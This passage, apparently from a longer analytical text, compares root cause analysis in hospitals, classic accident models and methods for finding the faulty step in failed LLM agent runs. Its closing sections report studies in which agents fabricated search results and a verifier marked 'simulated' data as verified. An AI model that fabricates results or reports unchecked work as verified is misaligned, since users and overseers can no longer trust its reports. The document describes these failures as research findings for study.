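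Explanations of the model's behaviour are the most likely to be wrong when the written steps did not produce the answer. If the friend's remark made the model more likely to misread both the discount and the fee, correcting either line might improve the answer, but neither line would have caused the failure. A developer who trusted the chain would add an instruction about booking fees, and the next remark could sway the model just as easily. Running the question again without the remark would expose the problem, but a developer reading only the five steps would have no reason to try it.

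An agent's actions are more reliable evidence of what caused an error than its stated reasons. If an agent issues the wrong refund, the money leaves the account whether or not the agent described its reasons correctly. An investigator can attribute the loss to the refund without knowing why the agent issued it.

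## Root cause analysis and its critics in patient safety

An investigator who knows which action caused the harm still has to work out why it happened and what to change. Hospitals have worked on this problem since the late 1990s, mostly with root cause analysis (RCA), a family of methods for tracing an incident back to its underlying causes. The dispute over RCA raises many of the same questions as the search for a faulty step. Hospitals can experiment less, though, because they cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try a different action.

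### How root cause analysis reached hospitals

Investigators first used RCA on industrial accidents, according to *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Reformers brought it into medicine when they began looking to aviation and nuclear power for ways to make hospitals safer. In 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring an RCA after the most serious incidents, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. By 2009, 25 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report serious adverse events, and many states also required an RCA.

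Root cause analysis (RCA) distinguishes active errors from latent conditions. People make active errors while working directly with a complex system, for example by giving the wrong drug. Latent conditions are weaknesses already present in the system that do harm only in combination with other events. An RCA is supposed to trace the active error back to latent conditions, because removing those should also protect future patients.

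The primer gives an example in which this worked. A patient underwent a heart procedure intended for somebody with a similar name. The root cause analysis found 17 separate errors and no single root cause, although the hospital could have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number. A neurosurgery resident suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists, who were at a delicate point in the procedure.

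Hospitals adopted root cause analysis without some of the conditions that had supported it elsewhere. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) point out in *The problem with root cause analysis* that other high-risk industries use expert accident investigators trained in interviewing and in how people interact with equipment. Hospitals usually give the job to a local team, whose members may have to keep working with the people they investigate.

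### An investigation step by step

*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses a kidney transplant that had gone well until its last minutes. The surgeon asked the anaesthetist to give 3,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The team then noticed bleeding, could not find its source, and gave transfusions as the patient's blood pressure fell. When the anaesthetist went back over the drugs, he realised he had given 30,000 units. He reversed the heparin with another drug, but the new kidney could no longer be saved and the surgeons removed it. The patient recovered and went back to dialysis to wait for another transplant.

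The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends that such an incident be investigated by a team of four to six people, none of whom took part in it. The team should start within 72 hours and finish within 45 days. In the transplant case, its work would go roughly as follows.

1. The team reconstructs the timeline from records, interviews and a visit to the operating theatre. It runs from the order for 3,000 units to the discovery of the overdose.
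2. The team compares what happened with what should have happened. The tenfold dose stands out, and so may the time that passed before anybody checked it.
3. For each difference, the team asks why. The foundation supplies 75 prompts for this stage, including whether staff had slept enough and whether the design of the equipment made mistakes unlikely. It also suggests asking why an action made sense to the person at the time.
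4. The team lists the contributing factors, with evidence for each, and keeps looking after it has found one.
5. The team recommends actions. For each action, one named person becomes responsible for carrying it out by a set date, and the hospital measures whether it worked.

The foundation ranks possible actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. It rates training, warnings, new written policies and having one person review another's calculation as weak. Having two nurses calculate a dangerous dose independently is intermediate, presumably because the second nurse cannot simply accept the first one's figure. The strongest actions include equipment that physically prevents the error, such as tubes that fit only the correct connector. The foundation recommends that every analysis produce at least one strong or intermediate action.

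In the transplant case, the surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained to senior managers about "incompetence". The patient safety officer tried to keep the investigation open, but everyone involved already blamed the anaesthetist. Under pressure from the chief medical officer, the head of anaesthesia dismissed the anaesthetist. The completed analysis dealt only with the anaesthetist's conduct, and the hospital changed nothing that might prevent another tenfold overdose.

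His mistake was plainly an active error, and a correct dose would probably have saved the kidney. An evaluator looking for a decisive step would reasonably have named the injection. But naming it does not explain how a trained anaesthetist came to give ten times the correct dose, and the next anaesthetist will work under the same conditions.

### Eight challenges, and which of them concern a single cause

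The year before, Peerally, Dixon-Woods and two other researchers had listed eight challenges for RCA in healthcare. The transplant case illustrates several of them.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| The search for "the" root cause | A simple story displaces an account of several interacting factors | Single cause |
| Poor investigations | Local teams lack time, training and reliable information | Skill |
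| Political hijack | Hierarchy, working relationships and partisan interests shape the report | Politics |
| Weak risk controls | Teams settle for reminders and similar measures | Follow-up |
| Poor feedback | The staff who could use the findings never hear of them | Follow-up |
| Isolated analysis | Each hospital studies its own incidents one at a time | Scope |
| Confusion about blame | Hospitals promise not to blame anyone while disciplinary and legal processes continue | Blame |
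| Many hands | Many people and firms contribute, and none is responsible for the solution | Responsibility |

Most of these objections would still apply if every incident had exactly one cause. A powerful surgeon could still suppress the finding, an untrained team could miss the cause, and a hospital could respond with a weak fix such as a poster. Only the objection to looking for "the" root cause depends directly on incidents having several causes. The problem of many hands depends on this partly, because responsibility is easiest to lose when several organisations have contributed.

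Critics also object to analyzing incidents in isolation, because a clear explanation of one incident may be a poor guide to what the hospital should fix. If a rare combination of events caused the incident, the hospital could spend heavily on preventing that combination and neglect a more common danger.

Peerally and colleagues open their article with a case that is easy to misread as evidence against single causes. A team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during routine cataract surgery, but soon noticed and replaced it safely. The investigators found two contributing factors: the surgeon and an assistant had each brought a lens into the room, the assistant's being the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another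 surgeon in the same hospital selected the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

The investigators had not reduced the first incident to one cause, so that was not what let the second one happen. Their remedies were weak. They relied on people being careful, and the protocol relied on one person in particular. (A single recurrence is limited evidence even of that, since it doesn't show how many mistakes the new rules prevented.)

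Peerally and colleagues propose mostly organisational remedies. They want professional investigators, a recognised role for patients and relatives, and a clear division between bodies that investigate incidents to learn from them and bodies that judge conduct. They also want hospitals to analyse similar incidents together and to look for hazards before anyone is harmed. A hospital could adopt all of this without changing its view of how many causes an accident has.

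They consider it wrong to ignore accountability when someone has been grossly negligent, even though most errors come from defects in the system. They are also wary of decision charts that sort each act into acceptable or unacceptable, because such charts leave out the circumstances. The foundation sends crimes, abuse of patients, work under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process, and it forbids using the findings of an RCA to punish staff. Nothing in the published account of the transplant suggests that the anaesthetist's conduct belonged in any of those categories.

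### Five whys and one path

The popular "5 whys" technique, which comes from Toyota's production system, pushes investigators towards a single cause. The investigator asks why the problem occurred, then why that answer is true, and so on until the fifth answer, which becomes the root cause.

Teachers often introduce root cause analysis with an inaccurate story about the Washington Monument. In the story, harsh cleaning chemicals were wearing away the stone. Cleaners needed the chemicals to remove pigeon droppings, the pigeons came for spiders, the spiders came for midges, and the midges came because the lights went on at dusk. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. The real events took place at the Lincoln Memorial, where pigeons were not an issue and the cleaners were mostly washing off midges. Turning the lights on later reduced the midges, but visitors who had come to take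 photographs complained, and the lights went back to their old schedule. The investigators had found a real cause of the dirt but had not considered what the lights were for.

A more basic weakness of the technique is that most "why" questions could have been answered differently. Two teams investigating the transplant might produce the following chains. The answers are invented because the hospital never looked for the real ones.

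| Why? | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient received ten times the intended dose | The bleeding continued for too long |
| 2 | The anaesthetist picked up the stronger of two vials | Nobody thought of checking the heparin |
| 3 | The two vials look almost the same | The surgeon was sure that a blood vessel was leaking |
| 4 | The hospital buys both from one supplier | Staff rarely question this surgeon |
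| 5 | Nobody tests drug labels before buying | Managers tolerate his behaviour |

Both chains could be entirely true. Team A would reform purchasing, Team B would reform the management of senior surgeons, and neither would notice the other's problem. Asking better questions within one chain doesn't help, because a chain allows only one answer at each level. A tree would include both chains, because it allows every event to have several causes.

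The technique also assumes that the most distant cause is the best one to correct. If the hospital stocked only vials that contained too little heparin for a serious overdose, nearly everything in both chains would become irrelevant to this kind of accident, even though the change acts on the injection, the event closest to the harm. More distant causes can still deserve attention. Fear of questioning surgeons, for example, could contribute to many different accidents, as the silent resident in the wrong-patient case suggests. The best place to act depends on what each change would prevent and what it would cost, not on the cause's position in a chain.

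A defender of the 5 whys could reply that a team can ask "why" about several events and follow more than one answer each time. The foundation lists the technique as an optional tool and tells teams not to stop at one contributing factor. But a team that follows every answer ends up with a tree of causes and loses the simplicity that made the technique popular.

### Where an investigation stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so even a complete tree has to end somewhere. A team that blames confusing labels can ask why the supplier chose them, why the regulator allowed them and why the law gave the regulator so little power. Someone has to decide where to stop, because the events don't determine it, and the cause at that point is then called the root.

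Peerally and colleagues suspect that teams may end their analysis at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that everybody with influence can accept. In the transplant case, blaming the anaesthetist suited the surgeon and required nothing further of the managers. Deadlines also encourage teams to stop early. British hospitals had 60 days for an investigation and American hospitals had 45, and a team short of time may treat finishing the report as the goal.

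Investigators may also stop tracing causes when they reach something they have no authority to change. A hospital team investigating an overdose cannot redesign the drug company's vials, so it may leave the vials out of its analysis and recommend that staff read labels more carefully. Peerally and colleagues describe how hospitals end up taking responsibility for hazards that they lack the legal power or money to remove. A regulator investigating the same overdose could agree with the hospital on every fact and still find a different root cause.

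The most reasonable place to stop tracing causes is at something the investigators can change, since they are trying to prevent the next accident. Even then, the phrase "root cause" is misleading, because it implies a discovery about the accident when the choice depends partly on what the investigators can change. Philosophers have long argued about what justifies calling one of many conditions *the* cause, and practical control is one of the proposed answers.

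The foundation's rule is that an analysis should never stop at human error as the root cause. The panel reasons that if a well-meaning and well-trained person makes a mistake in ordinary working conditions, something in those conditions made it easier, and other people will repeat it. Disciplining or retraining that one person leaves everyone else exposed to the same conditions.

The rule would have kept the transplant investigation going, but it provides no stopping point. People also make mistakes when they design labels, write purchasing policies and set staffing levels. If human error is never a root cause, a team that traces the overdose to a purchasing manager's mistake has to look for whatever made that mistake likely, and must keep going if that was also a human error. The rule makes more sense as a warning against stopping at the person nearest the patient.

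More usefully, the foundation says teams should recommend the most effective actions they can think of, without ruling any out because of cost or authority. Senior managers then approve or reject each action and record the reasons for any rejection. The investigation still stops at what the hospital is willing to change, but anyone who reads the record can see who made that decision and why.

### What hospital analyses recommended

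Complaints about weak recommendations have some numbers behind them. In a study published in 2017, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State had carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. Those contained 499 solutions, or 4.7 each on average. (The abstract gives a total of 731, but the detailed results and the percentages fit 499.)

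| Proposed solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Change to a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Change to a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to information technology | 23 | 4.6% |
| Change to the institution | 9 | 1.8% |
| All others | 91 | 18.2% |

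Some members of the team had earlier worked with frontline staff and safety experts to rate types of solution. They rated changes to technology and institutions as the most effective and lasting, and counselling and discipline as the least. Technology and institutional changes make up only 6.4% of the solutions in the table. Process changes are harder to judge because the category includes both useful redesigns and new instructions that staff may forget.

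In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's counting policy was effective "despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Kellogg and colleagues consider the finding that people make mistakes trivial. If someone forgot a step, a useful solution would change the work so that it relied less on memory.

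Objects left inside patients also kept recurring throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. This is limited evidence that the analyses failed, because there were 25 such events, about three a year, in a hospital that performed roughly 35,000 operations annually. At that rate, the yearly count would vary a good deal by chance, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the analyses. The distribution of solutions is stronger evidence, although it comes from one hospital and predates the RCA2 guidance.

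A good recommendation helps only if the hospital carries it out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of the actions their own root cause analyses recommend.

### The case for the defence

Practitioners who defend RCA accept many of these criticisms. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a newsletter for hospital safety staff, replied to Peerally and colleagues in *Forget Brexit* (2016). It agreed with them about most of the pitfalls but still considered RCA probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. When further critical articles appeared in 2017, Patient Safety Solutions answered that "The RCA is not dead" and urged hospitals to use RCA on near misses too.

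The defenders mainly argue that the faults lie in how hospitals carry out the analyses. The foundation's panel blames insufficient support from senior managers and a lack of standard procedures for choosing incidents, finding remedies and checking results. *Root Cause Analysis*, an account in the trade magazine PSQH of a workshop led by the panel's two chairs, reports similar complaints from hospital staff about poor training, inadequate leadership and a lack of follow-up, though some staff described effective programmes.

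The foundation has a good answer to the charge that RCA assumes a single cause. It agrees that the name wrongly implies one, but its instructions require a search for several. The 17 errors in the wrong-patient case show that investigators could find multiple errors under the old name. The foundation also publishes warning signs of a failed analysis, including naming an individual as the cause, proposing no strong or intermediate action, and proposing no corrective action at all. The transplant investigation had all three, so a defender can fairly say that it was a bad RCA by the method's own standards.

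The argument is less convincing when bad analyses are common, and the foundation itself describes hospitals with robust programmes as more the exception than the rule. It also reasons that when competent people keep making the same mistake, one should look at their working conditions. The same should apply to investigators who keep producing weak reports. Their deadlines, place in the hierarchy and tools, including the name of the method, may all contribute.

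The foundation does try to change those conditions, with protected working time, standard tools and a board that reviews the results. Hardly anyone has tested whether this is enough. Vincent, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*, reviewed research on incident analysis from 1990 to 2024 and found 20 studies that met their criteria. Fifteen mostly described what an investigation had found, and only five examined the process of analysis. None used an experiment or compared methods directly.

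They also call for research into how much investigators agree when they interpret events. Researchers who label AI failures have begun to measure this kind of agreement, but in patient safety it is still largely unknown whether two teams given the same incident would find the same causes.

### Systems analysis and the English framework

Some critics want to replace the name "root cause analysis". The London Protocol, a British method first published in 2004, has always used the name "systems analysis". In HealthManagement (2006), its developers gave the familiar reason that an incident usually has many contributing factors. They added that the real purpose of an investigation is to learn about weaknesses in the healthcare system, rather than to find out what caused one particular incident. Vincent and colleagues describe this as using the incident as a "window on the system".

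This changes the question as well as the name. Suppose the transplant investigators had found that the operating theatre's alarm was broken, but that a working alarm would have made no difference to the overdose. The broken alarm would not help explain the lost kidney, but investigators using the incident to examine the hospital should still report it. The primer also mentions the proposed name, and warns that labelling some factors as causes draws attention to individual holes in the "Swiss cheese", a well-known image of layered defences, and away from how the layers fit together. The foundation thought the old name was too well established to drop, so it only added "and Action", making the new name RCA2, or "RCA squared".

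England has gone further. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework has replaced rules under which every serious incident led to an investigation, with a comprehensive report due within 60 working days. *The new patient safety incident response framework* summarises plans from 2019 to drop the term "root cause analysis" and to stop asking safety investigators to judge whether an incident was avoidable, who was liable or whether staff were fit to practise. That last change is aimed at blame and would make sense even if every incident had a single cause.

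NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022, updated September 2025) advises investigators to explore several interacting factors instead of looking for a root cause. It says they should consider what individuals did in the context of the whole system, and use tools that don't restrict them to one line of analysis. The tool it recommends, SEIPS, divides a system into six parts: people, tasks, tools and technology, the internal environment, the organisation and the external environment. The guide also recommends studying everyday work, including how staff normally adjust to changing conditions.

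The guide partly agrees with RCA's defenders, saying that RCA was designed to look at systems but that the health service never fully put this into practice. It also says that RCA encourages simple cause-and-effect thinking and has consistently failed to deliver the benefits needed. The only source it gives for this is the article by Peerally and colleagues, a critical essay that did not measure results. England therefore changed its policy based on a plausible argument and much experience, but little comparative evidence.

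SEIPS makes it harder to overlook a whole category of causes, which answers the main objection to the 5 whys. It helps less with deciding where to stop, because investigators can still trace the causes under each of its six headings back indefinitely.

The framework does establish when to stop investigating incidents of the same kind. If a hospital already understands why patients fall and is working on the causes, it can put its effort into that work instead of another investigation. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths more likely than not due to problems in care. For others, staff can choose a shorter method, such as a discussion at the scene soon after the event.

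Staff seem to like the change. Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation framework* describes a review by HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body. The review found that staff were positive about what the framework could do for patient safety but needed more resources and support to apply it consistently.

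The most direct comparison so far comes from a large mental health trust. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared all seven full investigations from a year under the new framework with seven chosen at random from the 28 completed in an earlier year under the old rules. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions, and the average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The clearest improvements were in involving the people affected and taking a systems approach. Scores for treating human error as a symptom of a wider problem rose from 0.86 to 1.43, but with so few reports, that difference could easily be due to chance.

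The scores partly measure whether investigators followed the new policy, because the questions reflect the framework's requirements. On one question, reports score higher if they avoid counterfactual reasoning. This is sensible if it discourages sentences about what a nurse should have done, which don't explain what she did. But investigators can't avoid such reasoning altogether, because anyone who recommends a new alarm assumes it would make a similar incident less likely.

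The new reports contained 135 solutions, about 19 each, compared with 57, or about eight each, in the old ones. The trust was now completing a quarter as many full investigations, so its staff may have had more time for each. The investigators had also adopted a broader view of causes, and more of their solutions concerned the organisation, while the old ones most often concerned particular tasks. Under both systems, however, most solutions were administrative controls such as training and revised procedures, which Challinor and colleagues place in the least effective of three categories.

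## Accident models with many causes, and failed AI runs

Hospitals took root cause analysis from industry, where engineers, psychologists and sociologists have argued for almost a century about what an accident is. Their models have different implications for naming a single cause. AI researchers have begun to study failed agent runs in a similar way.

### Heinrich's dominoes

Herbert Heinrich worked for the American insurer Travelers and published his theory of accidents in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. He concluded that an injury "invariably results from a completed sequence of factors". The sequence has five factors, each setting off the next like falling dominoes: the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or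 physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.

Even in this simple model, every injury has several causes. Removing any domino before the last leaves the later ones standing, so every earlier factor is decisive.

Heinrich nevertheless counted causes as if each accident had only one. He attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts and 2% to "acts of God", as the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) reports, and the rest to unsafe conditions. Because these shares add up to 100%, there is no category for an accident that needed both a careless worker and an unguarded machine. Somebody had to choose one domino for each accident. Choosing the unsafe act may be practical, since a factory manager can do more about it than about a worker's ancestry, but that doesn't make it more of a cause.

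Representing the ticket chain requires two rows of dominoes, not one, because the wrong discount doesn't make the model misread the fee. Both rows end at the same domino, so removing a domino from one row doesn't stop the other row from knocking down the last domino.

### Reason's Swiss cheese

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, physical barriers, trained staff and written procedures all have holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

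Both active failures (called "active errors" in root cause analysis) and latent conditions make holes in the defences. Active failures usually weaken the defences only briefly. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers. They can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting weakness in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

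Reason originally called these weaknesses "latent errors". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) explains that he changed the term on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. A reasonable decision can therefore be a necessary part of an accident, and an investigator who looks only for wrong steps will miss it.

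In Reason's model, no single factor is enough to cause an accident, and removing any one of the contributing factors would have prevented it. An investigator can therefore name several decisive failures, but the model gives no reason to single one out.

Reason advises correcting latent conditions before active failures. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. This advice is about prevention and doesn't mean that the most distant condition is the real cause. Reason himself warned in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes. Other critics feared that investigators would hunt for "latent offenders" even when ordinary human error had contributed most.

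The ticket model has one slice of cheese, the check in step 4, and gives a wrong answer 45% of the time. If a developer adds a second check that also catches 25% of errors, and the two checks are independent, the rate of wrong answers falls to about 34%. If the second check misses every error the first one missed, the rate stays at 45%.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, calls the Swiss cheese model just another version of Heinrich's dominoes. She objects that it assumes independent barriers whose holes line up partly by chance, and that it treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event.

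In real systems, defences often weaken together. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), gives the example of the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster. Under pressure to save money, the company had stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. A worker then left out a safety disk while washing pipes. Many defences were weak at once because of the same cost-cutting, not bad luck.

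Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Leveson has misread the diagram, in which the accident is the final event. They add that the critics consider only the simplified 2000 version. In a 1993 version, Reason drew a separate path from management decisions directly to the defences, because accident reports had shown him that a disaster can happen without any active failure. They also quote Reason's admission that no experiment could refute the model. He never intended it as a theory to be tested by experiment and cared more about its practical use.

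The reply answers the objection about the final event but only partly answers the one about independence. Reason wrote that latent conditions can both provoke errors and weaken defences, so he allowed for common causes, but the picture of separate slices with wandering holes still suggests that the failures are independent. The appeal to practical use also has a weakness. In a survey by Perneger (2005), which Larouzee and Le Coze discuss, health professionals who were comfortable with the model looked at the picture without text, and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes.

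### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inherent in the systems where they occur. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow considered accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they should be expected eventually, even if rare.

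Extra safeguards may not help, because they also add complexity. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that had two versions of its control software to protect against errors. All the software problems found in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

Perrow called accidents of this kind system accidents. He meant accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly, but Leveson applies the term even when no component fails. In one of her examples, a computer controlled the catalyst and cooling water for a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just gone into the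 reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

An investigator who reads the log will find no step at which the computer malfunctioned. The instruction to leave the controls alone, which is the obvious thing to blame, was probably sensible most of the time and dangerous only while the reactor needed more cooling. In Reason's terms it was a latent condition, so his model and Perrow's overlap more than their supporters' disputes suggest.

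Teams of AI agents could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent must summarise the ticket prices in ten words, and another must charge only for what the summary mentions. The summary omits the booking fee, so the second agent answers that the total is 180 euros. An annotator could mark that answer as the first false step, but both agents followed their instructions.

### Leveson's failures of control

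Leveson objects to any model that explains an accident as a chain of events. Like the critics of root cause analysis in hospitals, she thinks the "root cause" depends on where investigators stop tracing the chain back. Investigators also have to choose how to explain the link between one event and the next.

In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali in Colombia asked for clearance to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations linking the request to the wrong entry. For example, the pilot did not verify the new course, the printed chart identified Rozo as R although the computer required the full name, and the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers. People who agree that typing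 "R" was the fatal step may therefore still disagree about what to repair.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and machines must each keep some part of the system within safe limits, which requires feedback. An accident happens when this control is inadequate. For the Challenger space shuttle, an investigator would begin with the rubber rings that should have kept hot gas from escaping through a joint, and ask why they failed, why engineers chose that design and why nobody found the flaw during development. The investigator would then ask what feedback managers received, which included signs of erosion on earlier flights and engineers' worries about cold weather, and why they launched anyway.

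This approach doesn't identify a single cause, and it may be impossible to refute, because after any accident somebody can say that control was inadequate. Reason conceded much the same about his own model, so it seems fairer to judge both by the questions they lead investigators to ask. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes the fairly modest claim that the assumptions behind older safety tools are "no longer complete".

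Applied to the ticket chain, the four models direct attention to different things:

| Model | What an investigator looks for | What the ticket chain contains |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | A sequence in which each factor sets off the next | Two separate sequences, one from the discount and one from the fee |
| Reason | Active failures, weak defences and latent conditions | Two misreadings, a missed check and a standing tendency to misread fees |
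| Perrow | Interactions that nobody foresaw | None, because the steps are few and easy to follow |
| Leveson | A limit that nothing enforced, and the reason | A total that nothing reliably compares with the terms in the question |

### How 95 agent runs went wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, examines failed agent runs in similar detail. Wang and colleagues studied 88 runs from Who&When and seven from another public collection. For each run, they asked where the fault entered, how the resulting deviation spread, whether the log contained evidence against it, whether anyone noticed and what happened next. A language model, Claude, read every run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields.

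The fault occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, it was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, the agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed, and in 11% it misread or ignored something it had observed. In ten runs, the team never saw the real question because a manager agent had garbled it or replaced it.

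This origin came before the step that humans had labelled decisive in 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, by a median of three steps. In those runs, a plan or a list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption already, and the labelled step only acted on it. The origin and the labelled step were the same in 40 runs. In the other 11, the origin came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed because of a different one. If this reading is right, the labelled step in most of those 11 runs was a real error but did not cause the failure.

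In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

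An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the deviation. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop.

In Reason's terms, these look like defences with holes. But "the verifier failed" is a poor diagnosis, because verifiers fail for different reasons. Claude recorded incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier that checks sources might catch a fabricated fact, but it would not detect that the team was answering the wrong question.

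In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. That fault was in the agents' work in 26 runs and in the harness, the software that runs the agents, in eight. The record doesn't show whether either fault alone would have spoiled the answer, so these are not necessarily cases of overdetermination. But in these runs, about a third of the total, an evaluator can't assume that correcting one fault would have saved the answer.

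The harness faults are the clearest example of a latent condition. A content filter cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and in 25 of those the harness then issued an answer that no agent had given. The rule that produced this answer has no effect unless something else has stopped the agents. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25 runs, most often the one that browses the web. That agent may have made mistakes too, but a complete account of these failures must include the filter and the harness.

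### How far to trust the records

The main limitation is that a language model made the records. Wang and colleagues have no measure of agreement between human annotators, and they expect a human check might change some of the fault-type labels. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. The content-filter finding is more reliable because it comes from a text search of all 184 Who&When runs and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

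The instructions also partly explain some of the results. Claude had to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, so it is not surprising that origins came early and preceded the human labels more often than they followed them. An annotator who had to find the last uncorrected fault could report a much later median from the same logs.

The study includes only failed runs, which may make the agents' responses look less effective than they are. If an agent notices a false belief and removes it completely, the run will often succeed and be left out of the sample. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents correct their mistakes in general, or whether they ignore contrary evidence less often in successful runs. A reader who already knows that the run failed can also recognise contrary evidence more easily.

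Finally, the researchers did not choose the runs at random, and all of them involved answering questions or writing programs in isolated environments. Claude judged that an independent reviewer of the unused evidence could have found the fault in 74% of runs. Nobody has yet tested this by adding such a reviewer and rerunning the agents.

### When faults converge

An automated method has particular trouble when several faults lead to the same wrong result. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, published in April, represent an agent's run as a graph instead of a list. Each step is a node, and arrows connect it to the later steps that use its output. GPT-4o scores every step from 1 to 5, and the method then assigns blame as follows:

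1. If a step scores below a threshold, it counts as a failure.
2. If no step that feeds directly into it has failed, the failed step is a root cause.
3. If one or more of those earlier steps have failed, the method attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score.

On 150 runs from customer service, data analysis and document processing, the method correctly identified the root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the same judge scored the steps without the graph. Two human experts agreed 81% of the time. Across a set of 450 runs, the method classed 63% of failed steps as consequences of earlier failures.

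Independent failures converged on one step in 41% of the wrong attributions, or about 11% of all attributions. Another 33% of the wrong attributions involved a root cause at least three steps back, and in the remaining 26% the true cause had scored just above the threshold. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the method got convergent cases right, so we can't tell from the 41% how much harder convergence makes the task.

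The ticket chain shows how the third rule can go wrong. Step 3 uses the 190 from step 2, so an arrow connects them. Because both steps fail, the method treats the misread fee as a consequence of the wrong discount, although the two mistakes are independent. If the model had read the fee in a separate step, the method would find two root causes. But it would still attribute a failure in the final addition to whichever of the two had the lower score, even though a quality score doesn't measure how much a step contributed to the result.

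Guo and colleagues also tested the method by replacing the output of the supposed root cause with a correct one. The later steps then scored better in 26 of 30 failed runs, which is reasonable evidence that the chosen steps mattered. But the scores may have risen partly because the judge was given better inputs, and the researchers did not compare the result with correcting a different step.

### Differences between accidents and reasoning chains

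Nobody can repeat an accident with one event changed, so nobody can test Leveson's belief that something else would have triggered a disaster at Bhopal if the worker had fitted the safety disk. The belief is plausible, since a similar but less serious leak had occurred the year before. With the ticket chain, a researcher can correct the discount, generate the rest many times, and measure how often the answer is still wrong, which is in 37.5% of rollouts.

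Agents that act on the outside world lose some of this advantage, because a restart can't undo everything they have done. None of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system, so they offer no evidence about how serious this problem is.

A derivation also has a logical order that hospital care lacks. Each line should follow from earlier ones, so a flawed proof has a first false step. The nearest equivalent in a hospital or factory is the first departure from procedure, which is often harmless. Leveson points out that workers rarely follow written instructions exactly, because they have to get the job done in the time available. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, and she thinks this helps explain why they blame operators for 70–80% of accidents.

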